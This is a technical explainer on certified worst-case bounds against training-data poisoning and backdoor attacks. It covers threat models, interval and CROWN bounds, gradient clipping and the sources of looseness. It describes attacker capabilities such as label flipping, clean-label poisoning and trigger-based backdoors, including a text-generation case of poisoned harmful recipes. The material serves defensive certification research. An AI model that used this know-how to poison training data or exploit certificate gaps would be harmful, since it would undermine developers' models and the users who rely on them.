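# Worst-case certified bounds on data poisoning: why they are often loose and when they are still useful

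## What a certified poisoning bound promises and how its looseness is measured

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The attacker may edit, add or delete examples. The risk arises wherever developers train on material they did not produce, such as web pages or user ratings, and have too much of it to check every item by hand. Many defences search the data for traces of known attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can often evade it.

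A certified poisoning bound is a mathematical proof that an attacker who alters at most a stated part of the training data cannot push the model's error past a stated limit by any method, including methods nobody has thought of yet. The limit is often far too high. In bad cases it is an error rate of 100%, which no model can exceed, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

### Training, attacks and the certification problem

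A model is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, a list of numbers, and training is the search for good values. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial values θ₀. Each step takes a small batch of training examples and works out, for every example, how the loss L (a measure of the error on that example) would change if each parameter moved a little. It then averages these gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

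θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α × (average over the batch of ∇L(f(x, θₜ₋₁), y))

where y is the correct label and α sets the step size. If the starting values, the order of the examples and the other settings stay fixed, the final parameters depend only on the dataset D, and the whole of training becomes one function, θ = M(D).

An attacker poisons the model by making its developer run M on a different dataset D′. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) expresses the attacker's aim as a score J(θ) for the finished model, where a higher score means a more successful attack. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall quality, and J is its average loss on a set of test examples. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on chosen inputs, and J is the share of those inputs for which the output falls outside an acceptable set. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only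 when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern such as a traffic cone in front of a lane-detection system. J then counts the inputs for which some permitted trigger produces a wrong output, so the proof has to cover changes to the test input as well as to the training data.

The choice of J needs more thought for systems that write text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, separate stability, meaning that no word of the output changes, from validity, meaning that the output does not turn into some specific harmful text. Poison that changes the opening word of an answer from "You" to "To" breaks stability but is harmless. It is dangerous if poison makes a cleaning recipe combine bleach with ammonia, and a developer can learn little from a poor stability bound about whether an attacker could achieve this.

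Once J is fixed, the certification problem is a maximisation:

W = max J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D)

T(D) is the threat model, the set of datasets that the attacker could produce from D. W is the true worst case, and a certificate is a proof that W does not exceed some number C. In this formulation, the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the settings and the random seed that fixes the starting values and the order of the examples. The certificate holds only for that seed, so a developer who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate.

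### What the attacker may change

The poisoning budget determines how large T(D) is. In the bounded threat model, the attacker picks up to n training examples and changes the features of each (its pixel values, say) by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Setting ε = 0 gives label flipping, and setting ν = 0 gives a clean-label attack, in which every example keeps its original label and may look unaltered to a human reviewer. Under arbitrary substitution, the attacker can replace up to n examples with anything. This includes everything a bounded attacker could do, so for the same n the true worst case under substitution is at least as bad.

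Other papers define the attacker's budget differently. Ghitu and Wicker allow insertions and removals and count the items in which the two datasets differ, so replacing one example uses two units of budget. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) lets the attacker shift every feature of every training example, but only by a tiny ε. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to the features, the change to the label and the change to the test input. Rose and Oprea observe that existing defences typically report a single number for one of these limits, and they propose describing all the combinations of limits that a prediction withstands.

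The same letter can stand for different budgets. The 2025 method of Sosnin and colleagues assumes the attacker can choose a new set of n examples in every batch, because this makes the calculation tractable. The resulting bound also holds for an attacker who has n examples in the whole dataset, but it bounds the damage from a stronger attacker.

### Attack ≤ truth ≤ certificate

A certification method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. A method that computes W exactly is both. This is feasible only for small problems, so most researchers give up completeness and prove some C that lies above W. It is also possible to approach W from below. Anyone can choose a permitted dataset D′, train on it and measure J. The result A is damage that a real attack achieves, so it cannot exceed the worst case. Hence

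A ≤ W ≤ C

for the best known attack, the true worst case and the certified bound. (When the quantity is accuracy instead of damage, the order reverses, and the certified figure is the lowest of the three.)

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes both ends of this chain, the attack and the certificate, in one calculation. The solver searches for poisoned datasets, which serve as attacks, and proves limits, which serve as certificates. The problem is solved when the strongest attack matches the tightest certificate. On a toy task with 100 training points in two interlocking half-moons, this happened within the one-hour time limit for up to five flipped labels. From six flips onward a gap remained, and W lies somewhere inside it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles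 against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) similarly bounds the true value from above and below for very wide networks, with limits that nearly coincide.

Usually the ends are far apart, and the width of the gap does not show which end is at fault. Take some invented numbers. A model trained on clean data misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images. The threat model permits 20 label flips. The best attack that anyone has tried raises the errors to 80, and a certificate proves that they cannot exceed 400. At least three situations fit these facts:

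| True worst case (invented) | Errors the attack missed | Slack in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 310 |
| 240 | 160 | 160 |
| 390 | 310 | 10 |

If the true figure is 90, the model is robust and the bound is loose. If it is 390, the bound is nearly exact and the model is vulnerable to a severe attack that nobody has found. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow the possibilities. A new attack that caused 300 errors would rule out the two smaller figures, and a new proof with a limit of 100 would rule out the two larger ones.

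### Three meanings of "loose"

The slack, C − W, comes entirely from the proof. Often the proof replaces the reachable set, which contains all the parameter values that training could end in under some permitted attack, with a larger set that is easier to describe. The maximum of J over the larger set is at least as high. Interval bounds, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit, are the simplest case. Voting certificates have slack for a different reason. As Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out, the standard assumption is that a single flipped label can change the vote of any base model trained on it, though the model might withstand many flips.

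Rose and Oprea call some certificates "tight" because no better bound follows from the vote shares alone. Their method uses no facts about the particular dataset or learning algorithm, so a certificate that is tight in this sense can still lie well above what an attacker could do to the actual model.

People also call a bound loose when the threat model is stronger than any real attacker. The bound may then seem absurd even if C equals W exactly, because W is the worst case for an attacker who knows the random seed and can alter every image in the training set. In that case, the defender can improve the bound only by justifying a smaller T(D), and the gain depends on how small it is. In Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the certified radius was substantially larger when each poisoned image could move by a distance of at most 1 than when changes were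 unlimited. With a limit of 2, the radius was nearly the same as with unlimited changes.

Finally, the bound may look bad because the model is fragile. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) reports that an ordinary network for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart did worse than random guessing after 4% of its training labels were flipped. Any sound certificate for that network at that budget must therefore give a certified accuracy below 50%. The remedy is to change the model or the way it is trained. Rosenfeld's defended classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75% on the same task.

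The three causes can occur together. Lorenz and colleagues say that all three limit FullCert to small budgets. They consider over-approximation in the proof the main cause. The other two are an attacker who controls all inputs and a training process that is itself sensitive to small changes.

### The units, and why they do not convert

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly under every permitted attack. It falls as the attack budget grows. Because it combines accuracy with stability, a model that is right on 70% of the examples after clean training cannot exceed 70% at any budget. Sosnin and colleagues therefore use a separate label, "certified stable", for predictions that provably stay the same, whether right or wrong. A stable prediction that is wrong would have been wrong without the attack too,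 and Rosenfeld argues that stability is the more useful guarantee for loan or parole decisions, where the concern is that somebody tampered with the data to force an outcome.

The usual way of computing certified accuracy adds further slack. Researchers certify each test example separately and count the successes, which in effect lets the attacker prepare a different poisoned dataset for every example, although a real attacker must choose one. Suppose there are two test examples, and flipping one training label can spoil either of them, but each requires a different flip. With a budget of one flip, neither example has a certificate, so certified accuracy is 0%, even though the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. Certificates that treat the test examples jointly avoid this slack but require more computation.

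The certified radius of a prediction is the largest budget for which that prediction provably does not change. The true radius may be larger, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues call a certificate exact when the two are equal. They summarise a test set by the median radius, which is the number of label flips that half of the correctly classified examples withstand. Ghitu and Wicker instead define the radius as the smallest budget that changes the output, which is one more than the largest budget that does not.

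Some papers measure looseness in the model's parameters by adding up the distance between each parameter's lower and upper limits. This total width needs no test set, and it makes slack easy to see on a small problem. In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter model on 128 half-moon points, retrained it for every possible single label flip, and compared the results with limits from an exact solver. Every limit was exact, meaning that some flip moved the parameter all the way to it. Even so, the area in which they could certify predictions was slightly smaller than the area in which no flip changed the prediction, because limiting each parameter separately also allows combinations of values that no flip produces.

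Widths are also hard to compare between models. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. This changes the widths but none of the predictions.

There is also no general way to convert one budget into another. Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, a defence that takes a vote among 1,000 models. FullCert certifies against tiny shifts in all features, while BagFlip certifies against arbitrary changes to a few features or labels. Each did well under its own threat model but failed to carry over to the other. Where a conversion does exist, the converted limit can allow more attacks than the original. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel becomes a limit of 0.28 on the total (Euclidean) distance, since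 √784 = 28. The second limit also admits attacks that put the whole change into a single pixel, which the first forbids. A limit on distance gives no useful limit on how many pixels change, because an attacker can alter all of them very slightly.

Guarantees also vary in strength. FullCert's bounds hold with certainty, whereas methods that estimate votes by random sampling usually give bounds that hold with high probability. Rose and Oprea allow an error probability of 0.001. Comparing slack therefore requires the same trained model, J and T(D), which published figures from different methods rarely share.

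### Why training is harder to bound than a single prediction

Researchers developed many of these tools for test-time attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input to a finished model. Even then, Lorenz and colleagues note, certifying one pass through the fixed network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time on the hardest cases.

An attacker who can flip at most five labels among 100 training points with two classes has about 79 million options, and evaluating each one takes a complete training run. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) could solve label-flipping problems by exhaustive search only for very small budgets, such as four flips or fewer. If the attacker can also change the features by continuous amounts, the number of possible datasets is infinite, so exhaustive search is impossible.

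The calculation is also much longer. A prediction takes one forward pass through the network, while training takes a forward and a backward pass for every example in every batch, often over many rounds through the dataset. Each pass is also harder to bound tightly. At test time, the input is uncertain but the weights that multiply it are known. During poisoned training the weights are uncertain too, so the proof has to bound products of two unknown quantities. Each step of gradient descent starts from the uncertain parameters produced by the previous step, so any overestimate carries into the next step.

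## How interval bounds lose precision in a single training step

Most sources of slack already appear in a single step of gradient descent, which is short enough to follow by hand. Two methods, Abstract Gradient Training and FullCert (Lorenz and colleagues), carry intervals through this step in nearly the same order. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, and a 2025 paper by Sosnin and colleagues extended it. The methods differ mainly in the attacker, who controls n examples per batch in Abstract Gradient Training and can shift every example slightly in FullCert.

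### A box around the parameters

In both methods, the interval bounds on the parameters form a box with one dimension per parameter. At the start the box has zero width, because training begins from a single set of values. Each step takes the old box and the threat model and produces a new box containing every parameter setting an attacker could reach from the old one. After the last step, the certifier looks for the highest attack score J inside the box.

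The random seed stays fixed, so the starting values and the order of the examples do too. Sosnin and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot influence the hyperparameters (step size, batch size and number of steps). Because the order is fixed, the certificate would not cover a deletion that moved all later examples up by one place, which would change most batches.

The analysis can drop the assumptions of fixed starting values and a fixed data order, but the bounds become looser. Starting with a box that already has some width covers many initial values at once. To cover any order, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) suggest using the most extreme gradients in the whole dataset at every step, instead of those in the current batch. Every step then has to allow for the worst batch that could be drawn.

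### Interval arithmetic

For single numbers, the sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. The difference runs from the first lower limit minus the second upper limit to the first upper limit minus the second lower limit. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their limits. These rules give exact ranges when the two quantities vary independently, but overestimate the ranges when the quantities are linked. For example, if x lies in [0, 2], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [−2, 2] because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers.

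Neural networks mostly multiply matrices. Lorenz and colleagues use a method called Rump's algorithm, which describes each uncertain matrix by its centre m and its radius r (half the width of each entry's interval):

centre of AB = m_A m_B

radius of AB = (|m_A| + r_A) r_B + r_A |m_B|

This calculation needs only a few ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. When certifying a finished model, we know the weights A exactly, so r_A = 0 and the radius reduces to |m_A| r_B, which is exact for each output taken alone. During training, both matrices are uncertain, and the formula itself loosens the bounds. For example, if two independent numbers each lie in [0, 2], every centre and radius equals 1. The formula gives their product centre 1 and radius (1 + 1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the computed interval is [−2, 4], while the true range is [0, 4].

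FullCert uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle also push a true value just outside its interval. Lorenz and colleagues believe the effect is negligible in practice.

### The forward pass

In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds a bias and applies the ReLU function. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of an interval gives the exact output range. The bounds lose precision when a quantity affects the output through several paths.

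Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, give a small example. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1 in the clean data. The attacker may move each by up to 1, so each lies in [0, 2]. One hidden unit computes the sum x₁ + x₂, another computes the difference x₁ − x₂, and both pass through ReLU. The output is the second result minus the first. With intervals:

- the sum lies in [0, 4], and ReLU leaves this unchanged;
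- the difference lies in [−2, 2], which ReLU turns into [0, 2];
- the output lies in [0, 2] − [0, 4] = [−4, 2].

The exact range is −4 to 0. An output of 2 would need the difference to be 2 and the sum to be 0, but the sum is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes the difference 0 too. The interval bounds miss this because they don't record that both units use the same x₁ and x₂. All the weights in this example are still single numbers, so the bounds are loose even before there is any uncertainty about the parameters.

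### The loss gradient

The next step is to compute the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The loss here is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − output), for a training example whose correct label is 1. Its slope is −1 when the output is at most 1, and 0 when the output is higher. The true output never exceeds 0, so the slope is −1 whatever the attacker does. But the forward pass produced the overly wide interval [−4, 2], which includes outputs above 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the slope only to [−1, 0].

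How much looseness this stage adds depends on the loss function. For squared error, the slope is 2 × (output − label), and simple subtraction gives good limits. For classification, most developers use cross-entropy, whose slope for class c is p_c − y_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of the class and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the probability depends on a single score and always rises with it, so the limits on the slope are exact for a given range of scores.

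With three or more classes, p_c depends on all the scores through the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. Lorenz and colleagues point out that bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives poor results, because the score for class c appears in both. If three classes have scores in [−1, 1], the naive upper bound on a "probability" is e²/3, or about 2.46. Their refined formula uses the same value of that score in both places and gives a range of about 0.06 to 0.79. This range is exact for any one class, but the intervals still allow all three probabilities to be 0.79 at once, even though they must add up to 1.

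Label flips loosen the bounds further. With the model held fixed, relabeling a handwritten 3 as a 7 changes the slopes for only those two of the ten classes. But the interval version lets y_c range over [0, 1] for every class, so all ten slopes can move by a full unit. The 2024 paper notes that the bounds can be tightened if the attacker can flip labels only to or from particular classes. Without such a restriction, its guarantees are weaker for problems with many classes than for regression or two-class problems.

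### The backward pass

The backward pass works from the last layer to the first. The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation it multiplies and the gradient at the unit it feeds. Moving to an earlier layer multiplies the gradient by the weights and by the slope of ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a unit's input could have either sign, the interval for its slope is [0, 1].

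The backward pass reuses the activations, weights and ReLU states from the forward pass. Interval arithmetic treats each reused quantity as new and independent, so a unit can in effect be on during the forward pass and off during the backward pass for the same example.

In the small network, the gradient with respect to the sum unit's output is exactly 1, but intervals give [0, 1]. This does not immediately loosen the bounds on the six weights. Their gradient intervals have the same limits as an exact calculation would give, because each weight's gradient includes an input or activation that can itself be 0, so the spurious zero slope does not widen the interval. If the output unit had a bias, its gradient would equal the slope of the loss, which is exactly −1, but the interval calculation would return [−1, 0].

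Even when the interval for each weight is exact, the intervals together can include combinations of weights that cannot occur. The weight on the sum unit rises most when the poisoned inputs are 2 and 2, while the weight on the difference unit rises most when they are 2 and 0. The box formed by the two intervals includes the corner where both weights are at their maximum, but no single poisoned example can produce that result.

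A change to an example's features affects both the forward and backward passes, while a change to its label affects only the backward pass. So in regression, Sosnin and colleagues find label poisoning weaker than feature poisoning of the same numerical size, especially in deep networks. In classification, however, a flip moves the label across its whole range. On their half-moons example, allowing 5 flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as allowing slight changes to the features of 200 examples.

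### Combining the examples

The training step uses the average gradient over a batch of b examples. FullCert can average the examples' gradient intervals because its attacker may alter every example. If the attacker controls only n examples, this would make the bounds far too loose, so Abstract Gradient Training has separate rules for each threat model.

For bounded changes, the method computes two upper limits on each example's gradient. The limit u assumes that the example is clean and allows only for poisoning in earlier steps. The limit v also allows for the worst permitted change to the example itself. For each parameter,

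upper limit = (1/b) × [sum of all b values of u + sum of the n largest values of (v − u)]

and the lower limit follows the same pattern in reverse.

Arbitrary substitution needs a change to the training procedure. Consider a model that predicts θx and trains on squared error, so that one example's gradient is 2(θx − y)x. An attacker who can insert any example can set x = 1 and y = 1,000,000,000 and move θ almost as far as they like in one step. No finite interval contains all the results. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip the gradients: for each example and each parameter, any value above κ becomes κ and any value below −κ becomes −κ. Differentially private training usually scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, but clipping each entry separately suits intervals better. With u now an upper and l a lower limit on each clean example's clipped gradient, the rule becomes

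upper limit = (1/b) × [sum of the b − n largest values of u + nκ]

lower limit = (1/b) × [sum of the b − n smallest values of l − nκ]

In the worst case, the attacker replaces the n examples whose gradients most oppose the attack with n whose gradients support it as strongly as clipping permits. If there is no other uncertainty in the gradients, their average can move by at most 2nκ/b, where κ is the clipping threshold and b is the batch size. The certificate applies only if the developer trained the model with clipping at κ.

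The term nκ is loose because it allows a substituted example to push every parameter's gradient to the clipping limit at once. Often no such example exists. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, for example, the unclipped gradients of the ten weights that connect one feature to ten classes add up to zero, because the probabilities and the label entries each add up to 1. The ten gradients therefore cannot all be positive, but the rule allows +κ for all of them.

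#### Different worst examples for different parameters

Applying the rule to each parameter separately also makes the bounds looser. Suppose a model has two parameters, a batch has three examples, κ = 3, and an attacker may replace one example. Suppose also that the attacker can insert an example with gradient (3, 3), the most that clipping allows.

| Batch | Gradients for the first parameter | Gradients for the second parameter | Average gradient |
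|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3, 3, 0 | 3, −3, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Attacker replaces example 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 3, −3, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Attacker replaces example 2 | −3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | (0, 2) |
| Attacker replaces example 3 | −3, 3, 3 | 3, −3, 3 | (1, 1) |
| Upper limits from the interval rule | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | (2, 2) |

The rule computes the first parameter's limit by replacing example 1 and the second's by replacing example 2. Each limit is exact because a real attack reaches it, but reaching both at once would take two replacements, and the attacker is allowed only one.

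This can make certification fail even when a prediction is safe. Suppose both parameters start at 1, the step size is 0.1, and the model accepts an input when θ₁ + θ₂ is above 1.7. No real attack brings the sum below 1.8, so the prediction is safe. But the box includes (0.8, 0.8), where the sum is 1.6, so certification fails. In a network with thousands of parameters, the separate choices could together use every example in the batch, even with n = 1. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge this looseness and accept it because a box cannot represent that several parameters depend on the same choice.

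#### A new budget in every batch

The calculation also lets the attacker choose n new examples in each batch. With 10,000 training examples in batches of 100, a budget of n = 5 means the certificate covers up to 500 poisoned examples in one pass through the data, provided that no batch contains more than five. A developer who knows that at most five examples in the whole dataset are bad gets no tighter bound. Training on the full dataset as a single batch limits the total to five at each step, but the calculation still lets the attacker pick a different five at the next step, which someone who poisons a dataset once cannot do.

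One remedy is to assume a weaker attacker. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the attacker does not control the order of the examples and the poisoned ones are scattered at random, we can use statistics to bound how many will land in any batch. In the example above, suppose that 50 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned. The average batch then contains half a poisoned example, and the chance that any of the 100 batches contains more than five is below 0.2%. The bound for n = 5 per batch would then cover ten times as many poisoned examples in the dataset, but only with high probability, and only if the attacker cannot influence the shuffling.

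### The parameter update

Finally, the method subtracts the average gradient, multiplied by the step size α, from the old parameters:

new lower limit = old lower limit − α × upper limit on the gradient

new upper limit = old upper limit − α × lower limit on the gradient

The new radius is therefore the old radius plus α times the gradient's radius, so it can never shrink. This bound is loose because interval subtraction ignores the gradient's dependence on the parameter being updated. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so the gradient equals θ, and earlier poisoning has left θ somewhere in [−1, 1]. With α = 0.1, the true update multiplies θ by 0.9 and gives [−0.9, 0.9], so ordinary training would partly undo the attack. Interval subtraction instead gives [−1.1, 1.1], even though this batch contains no poisoned data. Lorenz and colleagues consider exact treatment of this subtraction one of the main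 advantages of MIBP-Cert. The effect becomes serious over hundreds of steps, as the next section describes.

### What tighter forward-pass bounds recover

Researchers developed CROWN to bound a network's outputs under attacks on trained models. It bounds each unit with two linear functions of its input, instead of the two constants that interval arithmetic uses. It then traces these functions back through the layers, so terms that share an input can partly cancel.

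In the small network, the sum is never negative, so its ReLU does nothing. The difference d lies in [−2, 2], and over that range ReLU(d) never exceeds d/2 + 1. Substituting gives

output ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2

which is at most 1 when neither input is negative. The upper limit falls from 2 to 1, halfway to the true value of 0. Here that is enough to settle the loss gradient as well, because the hinge slope is −1 for every output up to 1.

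CROWN uses a unit's upper line when its coefficient is positive and its lower line when the coefficient is negative. When the parameters are intervals, a coefficient's interval can include both signs, and the version by Sosnin and colleagues then uses a constant bound for that unit. CROWN therefore tends to lose its advantage as the parameter box widens, which is when tighter bounds would help the certificate most.

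CROWN can even give looser bounds than plain intervals. The width of a product of several interval matrices depends on the order of multiplication, and CROWN multiplies from the output backwards while plain intervals go forwards. On household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, but that plain intervals could be narrower for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments they computed both and kept the tighter limit for each quantity. They used only plain intervals for the backward pass, because straight-line limits on softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial limits of 0 and 1 on a probability.

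Combining CROWN with intervals may not clearly improve certified accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues compared the combination with FullCert, which uses intervals alone, on the two-moons dataset, with an attacker who could shift every training feature by 0.01. The combination certified 69.0% of test points, and FullCert certified 71.5%. The FullCert figure comes from its original paper and varied by about 11 percentage points between runs, so the difference means little. The lack of a clear gain does suggest that the forward pass was not the main source of lost precision in this test.

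That fits, since CROWN does not change the separate choice of worst examples, the renewed budget or the growing radius in the update. Even exact arithmetic within each step has limited effect if the result is then put back into a box. On the ten-parameter half-moons model, Sosnin and colleagues obtained a total parameter width after 14 steps of 339.7 with intervals, 198.5 with an exact solver applied to one step at a time, and 15.3 when they solved all 14 steps together.

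### Why researchers accept the slack

Each interval operation takes at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary one, and the total grows with network size at the same rate as in ordinary training. For a network with m layers of k units, the computation per example is proportional to mk² with intervals and to m²k³ with CROWN.

Actual running times vary more than these figures indicate. Sosnin and colleagues say their method typically takes less than twice as long as standard training, but in their measurements it took longer than that on two of four datasets. FullCert's overhead is larger on small problems, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to a less optimised software library.

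| Method and dataset | Ordinary training | With certified bounds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training, household electricity (per step) | 0.12 s | 0.25 s | 2.1 |
| Abstract Gradient Training, MNIST digits (per step) | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 1.5 |
| Abstract Gradient Training, retinal scans (per step) | 0.10 s | 0.96 s | 9.6 |
| Abstract Gradient Training, self-driving video (per step) | 42 s | 53 s | 1.3 |
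| FullCert, two-moons (100 passes through the data) | 0.5 s | 7.6 s | 15 |
| FullCert, MNIST digits 1 and 7 (one pass) | 0.38 s | 2 s | 5.3 |

Exact methods are much slower. For a two-layer network on two-moons, Lorenz and colleagues report about 0.01 seconds per pass through the data for plain intervals and 0.04 seconds for CROWN combined with intervals. Their exact treatment of each step took 19 seconds at the smallest poisoning budget they tried, for a network with about 100 parameters.

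## How the bound widens with training length, model size and poisoning budget

A training step that starts from a narrow box loses only a little precision, but training repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times, each time starting from the box that the previous step produced. The usefulness of an interval certificate therefore depends mostly on how fast the box widens. Some of the widening is real, because longer training can give an attacker more influence over the model, and the rest is slack in the bound.

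### A model with one parameter

Take the previous section's example again, a single parameter θ with loss θ²/2 and a step size of 0.1, but now let the poisoning continue. The gradient is θ, so the curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameter moves) is 1. At every step, the attacker can add to the gradient any number p from a range of width d, so the update is

new θ = θ − 0.1 × (θ + p) = 0.9θ − 0.1p

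Let w be the width of the range of values that θ could have. Each step really shrinks the old range by a tenth and adds a tenth of the poison's range:

true width: w → 0.9w + 0.1d

Starting from zero, this width rises towards d and never passes it. Interval subtraction instead adds a tenth of the gradient's width, w + d, to the old width:

interval width: w → w + 0.1(w + d) = 1.1w + 0.1d

After T steps, the true width is d(1 − 0.9ᵀ) and the interval width is d(1.1ᵀ − 1).

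| Steps | True width | Interval width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10d | 0.10d | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65d | 1.6d | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.99d | 116d | 117 |
| 100 | 1.00d | 13,800d | 13,800 |

The bound is exact for the first step because θ starts with a single known value. After that, the overestimate compounds, and the interval's width soon doubles about every seven steps. For curvature h and step size α, each step multiplies the width of the true range by 1 − αh but that of the interval by 1 + αh.

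In the same example, 22 steps of clean training bring θ ten times closer to the optimum, and the interval after those 22 steps is 7d wide. Another 22 steps bring θ ten times closer again, but the interval widens to 65d. Each further tenfold reduction in distance from the optimum makes the certificate in this example about nine times looser.

### Why the box keeps growing at the optimum

In the FullCert paper, Lorenz and colleagues analyse when training with intervals converges. They simplify the problem to gradient descent on the full dataset, with bounded gradients, a decreasing step size, and a loss whose gradient is zero only at a single optimum. With an exact certifier, certified training would converge whenever ordinary gradient descent converged on every permitted dataset, so only the attack could prevent convergence. Over-approximation can also prevent it.

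The usual convergence proof follows the squared distance between the parameter θ and the optimum θ*. With g for the gradient, one step changes this distance by

−2α(θ − θ*)g + α²g²

The gradient is positive to the right of the optimum and negative to the left, so the product (θ − θ*)g is positive and the first term moves θ closer to the optimum. The second term arises because the steps have finite size, and it stays small when the steps shrink.

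With intervals, the sign of that product is certain only while the box lies entirely to one side of every possible optimum. Each poisoned dataset has its own optimum, so the optima also form an interval, and the proof no longer holds once the two intervals overlap. In the one-parameter example without any new poison, if θ lies in [−1, 1], the product is θ², which is never negative, but interval multiplication gives [−1, 1], which allows movement away from the optimum. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the bounds start to diverge as soon as the box contains the optimum, which is where training is supposed to end up. The box then widens at every step, even if the clean parameters have stopped moving. In the MIBP-Cert paper, Lorenz and colleagues say that this often makes interval training diverge entirely. Their alternative solves each step exactly, which allows the bounds to shrink again,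 as the next section explains.

The FullCert analysis recommends few steps and a small step size, so that the box does not reach the optimum too early. These recommendations can conflict, because small steps help only if the developer does not make up for them with more steps. In the one-parameter example, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 produce about as much learning as 100 steps of size 0.1, but the interval is 21,000d wide instead of 13,800d. A single step of size 1 would reach the optimum with an interval width of d, which is exact. Real networks rarely allow this, because their curvature differs between directions and a step that suits the flat directions overshoots in the steep ones.

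Starting close to the optimum also reduces the training that needs a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues tested this by training models to different accuracies on 100 clean examples, then continuing with certified training. Models that started at 50% accuracy reached a certified accuracy of 75% on two-moons, where the attacker could shift every feature by 0.001, and 60% on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with shifts of 0.0001. Better starting models reached higher certified accuracy, but the improvement over the starting accuracy shrank as the starting model approached its best performance. The guarantee holds only if the 100 examples are clean.

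Abstract Gradient Training has the same limitation. In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues report that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. In an extreme case from the 2024 paper, they trained an MNIST classifier on all 60,000 examples at once for three passes, so training took only three gradient steps.

### How much of the growth is real

To separate slack from real growth, we need to know how much changing the data can actually change the trained model. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) studied this for stochastic gradient descent, which picks training examples at random. The paper sought to explain why trained models work on new data, and argued that a model that depends very little on any single training example cannot have overfitted badly. Its measure, uniform stability, is the largest expected difference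 in loss on any test example when one training example changes, averaged over the random order of training. It therefore also limits the average damage an attacker can do by replacing one example.

Hardt and colleagues compare two runs on datasets that differ in one example and follow the distance δ between their parameters. When both runs use an example that the datasets share, the distance becomes at most ηδ, where η is the expansion factor. When they reach the example that differs, the distance grows by at most a further 2αL, where L is the largest possible length of a gradient. For small enough steps, η depends on the shape of the loss:

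- A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction, like a bowl. Here η is below 1, so shared examples pull the two runs together.
- A convex loss never curves downwards but may have flat stretches. Here η is 1.
- A smooth non-convex loss, a common model for neural networks, may curve downwards. Here η can be as high as 1 + αβ, where β is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change.

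Interval arithmetic gave the bowl-shaped loss θ²/2 an expansion factor of 1 + α. Since β = 1 for this loss, that is also the factor the exact analysis allows for the worst non-convex loss. The interval is exact for the inverted bowl, −θ²/2, where the update is 1.1θ − 0.1p and the true width also follows 1.1w + 0.1d. The same interval width of 13,800d is therefore correct for the inverted bowl but 13,800 times too large for the upright one. The loss of a real network has both kinds of region, so rapid growth of the interval does not by itself show that the bound is loose.

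Solving the recursion gives a different rate for each kind of loss:

| Loss | Limit on the effect of one changed example |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Stops growing, however long training lasts |
| Convex | Grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes |
| Smooth non-convex, constant step size | Can grow exponentially with the number of steps |
| Smooth non-convex, step size c/t at step t | Can grow like a power of the number of steps |

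For convex losses and a dataset of N examples, the exact limit is (2L²/N) × the sum of all step sizes, so training for twice as long at a constant step size doubles the limit.

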